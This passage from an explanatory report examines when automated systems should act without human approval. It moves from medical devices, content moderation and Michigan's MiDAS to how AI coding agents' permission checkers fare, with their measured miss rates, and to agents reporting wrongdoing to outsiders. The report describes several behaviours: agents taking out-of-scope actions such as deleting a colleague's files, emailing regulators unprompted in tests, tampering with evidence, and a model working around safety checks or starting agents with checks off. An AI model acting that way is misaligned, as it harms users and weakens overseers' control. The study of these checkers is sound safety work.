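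The third column is surprising because fewer correct treatments ought to mean more deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower abnormal rhythms stop on their own. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which about 35% of episodes of one such rhythm stopped on their own. A device can therefore identify a problem correctly and still be wrong to act on it. Counting only false positives would miss these unnecessary treatments.

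The reason deaths fell is less certain. The trial's researchers thought fewer wrong shocks might mean less damage to the heart, but they cautioned that few patients had died, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*. *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy* found no clear link between wrong shocks and death, though it had too few patients to detect a small difference. The reduction in wrong treatments is better established. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* recommends either of the new settings, or those from another trial, ADVANCE III.

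Doctors don't know exactly how far they can raise the heart rate threshold for treatment. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only heart rates above 220 beats per minute. Wrong treatments occurred at a rate of 2% a year, and the doctors attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no comparison group, so it can't show whether 220 is better than 200.

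Noordman and colleagues propose letting the patient veto treatment. The device would sound an alarm on the patient's phone or watch, then deliver the treatment unless the patient pressed a button. Some wearable defibrillators already work this way. An AI agent should normally hold off on a risky step if it gets no reply, but here the lack of a reply suggests that the patient has fainted and needs the shock. The idea is untested in implanted devices, and the alarm could distract a patient who is driving.

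### When a block delays something necessary

Blocking an action does harm if the action was needed, even when blocking looks cautious. Brian Strom, who led the trial of painkiller alerts described earlier, also led a trial of a much stronger alert with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert was for patients prescribed warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients who take both. In one group, the software blocked orders for the combination. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians could lift the block only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs.

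Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of these alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) under standard practice. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and none came to harm.

The block prevented about 85 more orders in that group than standard practice would have, with one known delay for every 21 orders prevented. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many of those patients would have bled without it and how dangerous the delays were. We can't tell either from the trial's main measure, which was whether clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes.

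About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. After the trial, the hospitals kept the control group's procedure, in which a pharmacist calls whenever someone orders the combination. This escalates the order to a person who can ask why the patient needs both drugs. The ethics board had originally rejected the trial because the block seemed so obviously beneficial that it would be wrong to withhold it from the control group.

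### Mistakes that nobody reports

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules, and people to judge most of them. In March 2020 it sent many reviewers home because of COVID-19. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company let the software remove more videos by itself, accepting more mistakes, rather than limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check. For violent extremism and child safety it accepted especially low accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

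Tubefilter (2020) gives the total removals for the first half of 2020, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the appeals. The last row of the table, from Google (2022), covers a later period for comparison.

| Period | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
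| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | about 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% | 0.5% |

The last column gives only a minimum error rate, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of the removals in the second quarter of 2020. The software probably removed far more than 161,000 harmless videos, since YouTube says its reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. Applying the error rate among appealed removals to all removals would give more than 5 million mistakes, which is surely too high because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

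Automatic removal let YouTube act quickly. The Verge's *YouTube brings back more human moderators after AI systems over-censor* (2020) quotes an interview in which YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said that more than half of the removed videos had no views and more than 80% had fewer than ten. YouTube also reduced the harm from mistaken removals. A removal normally comes with a strike, and strikes can eventually lead to a creator losing the whole channel. When no person had reviewed the video, YouTube withheld the strike unless it was very confident of a violation. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. By September it was bringing reviewers back, and it now acts automatically only when its software is highly confident.

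Wrongly declined card payments are even harder to count. A cardholder who sees a fraudulent charge will probably dispute it, but an honest customer whose card fails may use another card or shop elsewhere. *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction Using Automated Feature Engineering* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a legitimate payment declined in the previous year. The paper's model, which compared each payment with the card's past use, produced 54% fewer false positives than a large bank's own system when tested on 1.85 million of the bank's transactions.

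A bank can also make a wrongful decline easier to reverse, for example by texting the customer to ask whether the payment was genuine and accepting a second attempt if it was. In the earlier fraud example, blocking an honest customer cost the shop $40. If the text message saved half of those sales and no thief could answer it, the average cost would fall to $20. The threshold for blocking without review would then fall from 40% to 20%, so the shop could block more payments.

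### One bad rule, applied thousands of times

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties, often with no employee involved. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the agency later reviewed more than 20,000 of the fully automatic findings and that 93% of them were wrong.

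About 28,000 other cases had involved staff to some degree. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff may have caught some of the system's mistakes, or they may have handled stronger cases.

Most of these reversals (72%) came from the agency's practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter to decide whether they were working while claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other nine weeks. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to $400 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout and concealed it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency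 got the missing information by contacting the claimant.

Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained suggest that MiDAS also often accused people based on incomplete information because of a fault in importing data, as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes. Choosing the threshold more carefully would not have fixed either problem, because the scores were based on false information.

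Mistakes were expensive and hard to undo. FOX 17 (2016) reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The state auditor found that the agency failed to give proper notice in 2014, so some people couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Those who did appeal joined a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

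Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that people whose property the agency had taken without due process could sue the state for damages. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### Conditions for acting alone

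| System | What waiting would cost | Undoing a mistake | Cost of one mistake | Notice | Limit on volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClueBot NG | Readers see vandalism for longer | Any editor can restore the text | A lost edit, annoyance | Message after a revert | Avoids repeated reverts |
| Facebook deletion | More violations in the thread | Not studied | A lost comment, sometimes a day's suspension | Warning to the author | Not studied |
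| Defibrillator | Possibly death | Impossible | Pain, possible heart damage | Usually none beforehand | Rate and delay settings |
| Drug-order block | Possible bleeding | Clinician certifies the need | Delayed treatment | Immediate | One drug combination |
| YouTube in 2020 | People watch harmful videos | Appeal to a person | A lost video, usually no strike | Email to the creator | Loosened on purpose |
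| Card decline | Loss of the payment | Customer verifies and retries | A lost sale, inconvenience | Immediate, often without a reason | Varies |
| MiDAS | Little | Slow appeal | Large fines | Often inadequate | None evident |

The strongest reason for a system to act alone is that serious harm would occur before a person could answer. Michigan had no such reason, because it could have delayed a penalty for weeks while an employee contacted the claimant. Of the reversals, 15% depended on that contact, which suggests the delay would have been worthwhile.

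Being able to undo an action matters more when the case is less urgent. A defibrillator may deliver a shock that nobody can undo because a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for a cardiologist. For an edit, a video or a payment, a designer can accept more mistakes if people can correct them quickly, which requires telling those affected what happened and how to object. A fine isn't reversible in practice if the appeal takes months and the person needs the money for rent.

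Separating temporary actions from permanent ones often helps. YouTube let software remove videos but left most decisions about strikes to people. A benefits agency could similarly let software pause a doubtful payment for a few days but allow only an employee to decide that there was fraud. Even a short pause would be hard on a claimant without savings, so the agency would need enough staff to resolve these cases on time.

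The system's operators should also measure its errors on cases like the ones it will handle, and limit how much it can do before someone checks the results. ClueBot NG's operators measured its errors before launch. In Michigan, it would have been enough for an employee to review 20 typical automatic findings. At an error rate of 93%, about 19 of them would have been wrong, and the agency could have stopped there instead of making tens of thousands.

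The acceptable error rate differs from system to system. Almost as many defibrillator patients received a wrong treatment as a correct one under conventional settings, yet earlier trials had found that the devices reduced deaths overall. But a benefits agency would do great harm if nearly half of its fraud accusations were wrong.

None of these studies randomly assigned cases to either automatic action or a prompt decision by a capable person. MADIT-RIT compared automatic settings with each other, the Facebook study compared deletion with hiding, and the Philadelphia trial compared a block with standard practice. The ClueBot NG breakdowns come closest to this comparison, but they show how much slower people were, not whether people judged the edits better. YouTube's figures can't settle how many harmless videos are worth losing to stop one that endangers a child, because that depends on how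 much weight the company gives to each.

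## How current AI agents divide approval, checking and independent action

Many coding agents now settle most approval questions without asking a person. A second AI model approves or blocks their riskier steps in the user's place. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default, and OpenAI's Codex offers it as an option.

### Three routes in Claude Code

Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the starting mode for most individual and team subscribers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in it on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take.

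Auto mode always allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that match a narrow rule written by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter. It suspends broader rules, such as one allowing any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

The agent can also edit files inside the project without a check. Developers usually keep a project under version control, which records every change, so they can inspect and undo these edits later.

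Everything else goes to the check, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and edits outside the project. More than twenty default rules block actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data to outsiders. A user's instruction can lift many of these blocks, but only if it covers the specific action, so "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. Anthropic has since added blocks that no instruction can lift, so a user who wants to send secrets outside the company has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) maps the points where coding tools force a human decision, including auto mode's blocks on deploying to a live service and merging unapproved code.

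The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to win approval, and the results because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. When its engineers included both, the check became worse at spotting overreach. But without them, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the check can't determine where the agent got that ID.

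### Two stages with different errors

The first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, and misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
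|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first stage can be over-cautious because a wrong flag only leads to a second look, whereas nothing later in the check will catch an action it lets through. The second stage can only release flagged actions, so it reduces wrong blocks but can't reduce misses.

Suppose 1 checked action in 1,000 overreaches. Out of 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly block about 8,500 others. The two stages together would catch 83 and wrongly block about 400. Adding the second stage therefore lets through 10 more bad actions but avoids about 8,100 wrong blocks. This is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 800 times as harmful as a wrong block, which it could easily be if the agent can delete a company's customer database.

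The 17% figure represents about nine actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission for the action. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

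### Why a block returns to the agent

When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The user usually doesn't have to do anything. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch before anyone received that control.

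A mistaken block then leads to one retry instead of halting a long job until the user comes back. Because a mistaken block is less disruptive, blocking is justified at a lower probability of harm, as with the bank that lets customers confirm a declined payment by text.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running without a user present. If wrong blocks occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of any given three actions all being wrongly blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. Three in a row therefore almost always means that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't or that the check is misjudging the task, and a person can tell which. The limit of twenty catches slower patterns, though at that rate a harmless session would also reach it after 5,000 checked actions on average.

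### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. It counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where a 7 is roughly as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The gap remained at every other severity level it tested.

Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the reported rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The sessions came only from accounts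 that had agreed to share their data. The comparison gives some reason to think auto mode is no worse than manual approval, but it can't show that switching modes would cut harm by more than half.

### When nobody has stated the limits

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on ambiguous tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose targets or limits were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits. Part of the reason is that it doesn't check edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task and don't think either figure refutes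 the other.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests to test newer versions of three products. Their permission checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it could delete. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the check approved the action.

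Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A check could have enforced such a rule only by guessing. The researchers then stated the limits in each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's files, and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
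|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure for the original requests is higher here than during the tasks because its decisions varied. On three occasions, it wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's wrong approvals fell from 10 to 1, but only because that model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

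Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the limits included, none proposed an out-of-scope action. These limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions seldom are. But asking the user one question at the start ("Only your files, or everyone's?") could help both the agent and the check, and would take the user a few seconds to answer.

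*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 instructions, most of them vague in some way, with confirmation prompts switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the combination, it affected the wrong target or went further than necessary. Agents were barely less likely to act when the instruction put the work on a shared or live system, where a mistake would do more harm, although the cost formula implies that the threshold for acting should be higher in such cases.

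### Codex and its boundary

OpenAI's Codex relies more on limiting what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that usually restricts it to the current project and has no network access by default. The agent acts alone inside the sandbox but must ask before going outside it, and by default the user answers the request.

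OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends most of these requests to a second agent instead of to the user. The boundary stays the same, and only the user can give permission to control another app on their computer.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| No check needed | Reading, searching, edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the checker reads | User's messages, proposed actions | Also tool results and the agent's visible messages |
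| After a block | Agent looks for a safer way or asks | Agent looks for a safer way or asks |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | User approves actions manually | Codex stops the current turn |

In Codex, a user can approve a blocked action for one retry, although the reviewer can still refuse it. Codex also reports review timeouts separately from refusals, so that the agent doesn't treat a timeout as evidence of danger.

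*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and asked the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar feature, reports that its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

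Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreach cases that researchers invented, while auto mode caught 83% of real ones. The difference doesn't show that auto-review is more accurate, because invented cases may be easier to recognize. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

The two companies disagree about whether the checker should read tool results. Yang and colleagues tested this on nine models using a common procedure. When the limits were stated, adding tool results cut the share of out-of-scope actions approved from 9% to 2%, because the checker could see, for example, who owned job abc123. Tool results didn't help with the original vague requests.

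Codex's reviewer also rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run where the user had stated the limits, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, yet approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. This resembles the earlier rule that requires a higher probability of permission as severity rises. But that rule is meant for cases where permission is uncertain, and here the user had set limits that excluded these actions.

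### Checking what a command does

A checker can also fail because the text of a command doesn't reveal its effects. A command to clean up a project may remove temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the script it calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment without network access, records what changed, and then asks an AI model for a decision. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

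The researchers prepared 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. With auto mode's check, 62.7% of the harmful tasks ended in damage. When Caper replaced that check within Claude Code, the figure fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked the necessary command in 2% of the harmless versions. These results don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because the researchers used other companies' models for the agent and the checker.

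Running a command before deciding whether to allow it helps only when the system can undo its effects. Restoring a folder doesn't recall an email or reverse a bank transfer, so those actions need a decision in advance.

### Probabilities and ordinary code

Claude Code and Codex let a language model make the final decision. Microsoft has demonstrated a design closer to the cost formula, in which a model supplies probabilities and ordinary code compares them with thresholds. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Srivastava, 2026) introduces a model that takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each one, but can't write text.

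Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) describes software that uses a model to check an agent's actions. The software sends the model the user's task, the material the agent has read and the proposed action, such as a $450 refund on a $45 order. In one request, it asks the model five questions, including whether the action is within the task, is destructive, or follows instructions hidden in something the agent read. Code then allows the action, asks a person or blocks it. The model typically answers in about 85 milliseconds, so the software can check every action.

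The confidence threshold for acting without approval is easy to change without retraining the model. Suppose the model estimates a 94% chance that a refund is authorized, and asking an employee costs $5. If a mistaken refund would lose the shop $20, the threshold is 75%, so the software should pay the refund. If the loss would be $500, the threshold rises to 99%, and the software should ask an employee first.

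The design depends on the probabilities being accurate. Microsoft describes them as calibrated and reports that rewording or reordering the answer options didn't change the model's answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Microsoft built the model by further training Qwen3.5-9B, which before that training overestimated its own success on command-line tasks by about 40 percentage points. The extra training may have corrected this. A company should still compare the probabilities with outcomes from its own agents before using them, particularly since the gatekeeper is a demonstration with five example actions. Microsoft (2026) has already released a successor, Decision-1.1.

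### Written rules about asking

Developers also train their models to follow published principles, which apply even where no permission check exists. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working. For example, it can ask its question and continue with something else, or make choices that people can reverse. According to the constitution, a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

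If Claude concludes that it shouldn't do what its user wants, it should choose a cautious response, such as raising the concern or declining to continue, over drastic unilateral action. It should preferably object before starting, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or not starting.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Its September 2025 version, since revised, requires an agreed scope for high-stakes work, covering which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop for approval. Both documents leave the exact threshold to the model's judgment.

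### How often agents and users stop the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving steps in advance to watching the work and stepping in.

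Most interruptions probably had little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action, though some corrections may have done so.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and requested approval in only 11%. Claude itself classified these reasons, and the study can't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

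The study also examined 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Claude judged that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% of all the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, which is probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Claude also couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

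At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. A person could review four requests carefully, but could hardly do the same for hundreds. Some agents would need far more reviews, because an agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible with every reply.

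## Whom an agent should tell when it finds danger or wrongdoing

An agent that finds a problem should normally tell its user, but sometimes the user is responsible for it. A bookkeeping agent might discover that the finance director it works for has been paying a supplier that doesn't exist. It could ask the finance director about the payments, tell someone else at the company, or email the police.

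An agent that contacts an outsider without being asked is acting on its own, and this is one of the hardest such actions to undo, because a company can't take back an accusation that a regulator or journalist has already read.

### Tests in simulated companies

Anthropic described this behaviour in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented drug company, and a simulated user asked it a simple question. While investigating, it found a plan to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. Before the user could intervene, it emailed a summary to the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, and copied the financial regulator and the news organization ProPublica.

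The model's instructions had encouraged this by telling it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against normal procedures. Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme actions with subtler instructions. It called such reporting "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

Models from other companies did the same. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* recounts an experiment in which the programmer Simon Willison gave models evidence of fraud and an email tool. Willison concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it to the authorities.

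*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave agents the narrower job of summarizing a company's internal documents and logging them. In 64 scenarios, the documents revealed wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine. Another 64 had the same format but no wrongdoing. The agents could also send emails and export, change or delete files. Each of 12 models went through every scenario five times.

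On average, agents contacted outsiders in 13.0% of runs with wrongdoing and 2.8% of runs without it, so they were responding to what the documents contained. But an agent with those rates would accuse more innocent companies than guilty ones if fewer than 18% of the document sets it read revealed wrongdoing. The rates also varied widely between models. This table gives them for six models across all runs, half of which involved harmless documents.

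| Model | Contacted an outsider | Contacted someone inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | 6.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.4% | 51.7% |

Training models to refuse harmful requests may be one reason some of them report wrongdoing to outsiders. Keluskar and colleagues also tested versions of four models that other developers had altered to remove these refusals. In scenarios with wrongdoing, the rate of outside contact fell from 43.4% to 6.9% for Gemma and from 27.5% to 0.3% for Mistral, but changed little for the other two models.

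The agents tampered with evidence in 32.2% of the runs with wrongdoing, more often than they reported it. Some of the documents mentioned a decision to delete records, which the agents may have taken as an instruction. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes agents that knowingly covered up fraud and violent crime for a company. It also notes that earlier tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI checked whether agents would secretly report crimes to the US or Chinese authorities, but didn't specify what the agents should have done.

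### What instructions change

None of the models in the table is a leading one today. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) found that simple changes to the prompt can make frontier models report again, so a low reporting rate under one set of instructions doesn't guarantee a low rate under another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a category for surprising behaviour that the model initiates, but its summary gives no rate for reporting to outside parties. The summary does describe unrequested actions, but Mythos 5.1 took them to finish the user's task, not to report anyone. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, it worked around safety checks or started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

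Instructions also affect whether agents tell their own users about a problem. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) had four models look up facts on a simulated message board that contained planted notes to another AI. Some notes were harmful, such as a request to cancel the user's reservation and hide the change. When these notes were in plain text, the agents told the user about a message to another AI in 16 of 128 sessions. When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, asking the agents to mention such messages, the number rose to 127 of 128.

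A company that wants its agents to report wrongdoing should therefore tell them so and name the person to contact. It can also prevent agents that don't need to email outsiders from doing so.

### How a ChatGPT conversation reaches the police

OpenAI has people decide whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software scans conversations and flags possible threats. Trained reviewers then read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass a serious case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

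The software escalates to OpenAI's staff, who decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. They made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 in the first half of 2026, all sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and software can recognize known images by matching them against a database. Predicting whether someone who writes about violence will commit it takes much more guesswork.

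### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account whose user had been describing violent scenarios. Employees debated whether to tell the police, according to CGTN (2026), which credits The Wall Street Journal. They decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

About eight months later, in February 2026, the account's owner attacked people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the police, eight people died, about 25 were hurt, and the 18-year-old attacker then killed herself.

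OpenAI has described its threshold for referrals in two ways. A statement quoted by The Standard put it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others." O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning." A believable plan for an attack next year would meet the first standard but not the second. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* reports that OpenAI defended having a high threshold by saying that overly broad referrals could cause distress.

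O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago" to allow for users who pose a risk without discussing a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police.

O'Leary doesn't mention OpenAI re-examining accounts it had banned under the old criteria. If the change came before the shooting, as the letter suggests, a second look at the most worrying accounts might have led to a referral in time. Nobody knows whether the police could then have prevented the attack.

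The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account. It promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to review its software's thresholds periodically, and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that it chose not to tell the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. Outsiders cannot easily judge what the reviewers should have concluded. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to hand over the chat history. The company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce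 documents (The Canadian Press, 2026).

### What is known about the referrals

OpenAI says its law enforcement referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 and every six months after that, but hasn't committed to publishing those figures.

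OpenAI cites in support the case of a Brazilian farmer. He is accused of telling ChatGPT, in conversations spread across two months, that he planned to attack the police and to kill his son, who is eight. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. The man's lawyer denies the accusation and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could change how his messages read, for example if they showed that he was using ChatGPT to write a story.

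### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI can also tell someone close to the user. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's. If software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents. They receive only the information needed to keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversations.

In July 2026 OpenAI began notifying parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI is working on a similar notice for accounts that it pauses because the user repeatedly discusses violence.

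OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact, whom the company would notify when the user might need support. This avoids much of the privacy problem because the user agrees to the alert in advance and decides who gets it. It probably suits suicide risk better than planned violence, since someone planning an attack has little reason to sign up. Parental alerts don't require the teenager to choose a recipient, but they could make matters worse if a parent is causing the distress.

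### How many innocent people a rule would report

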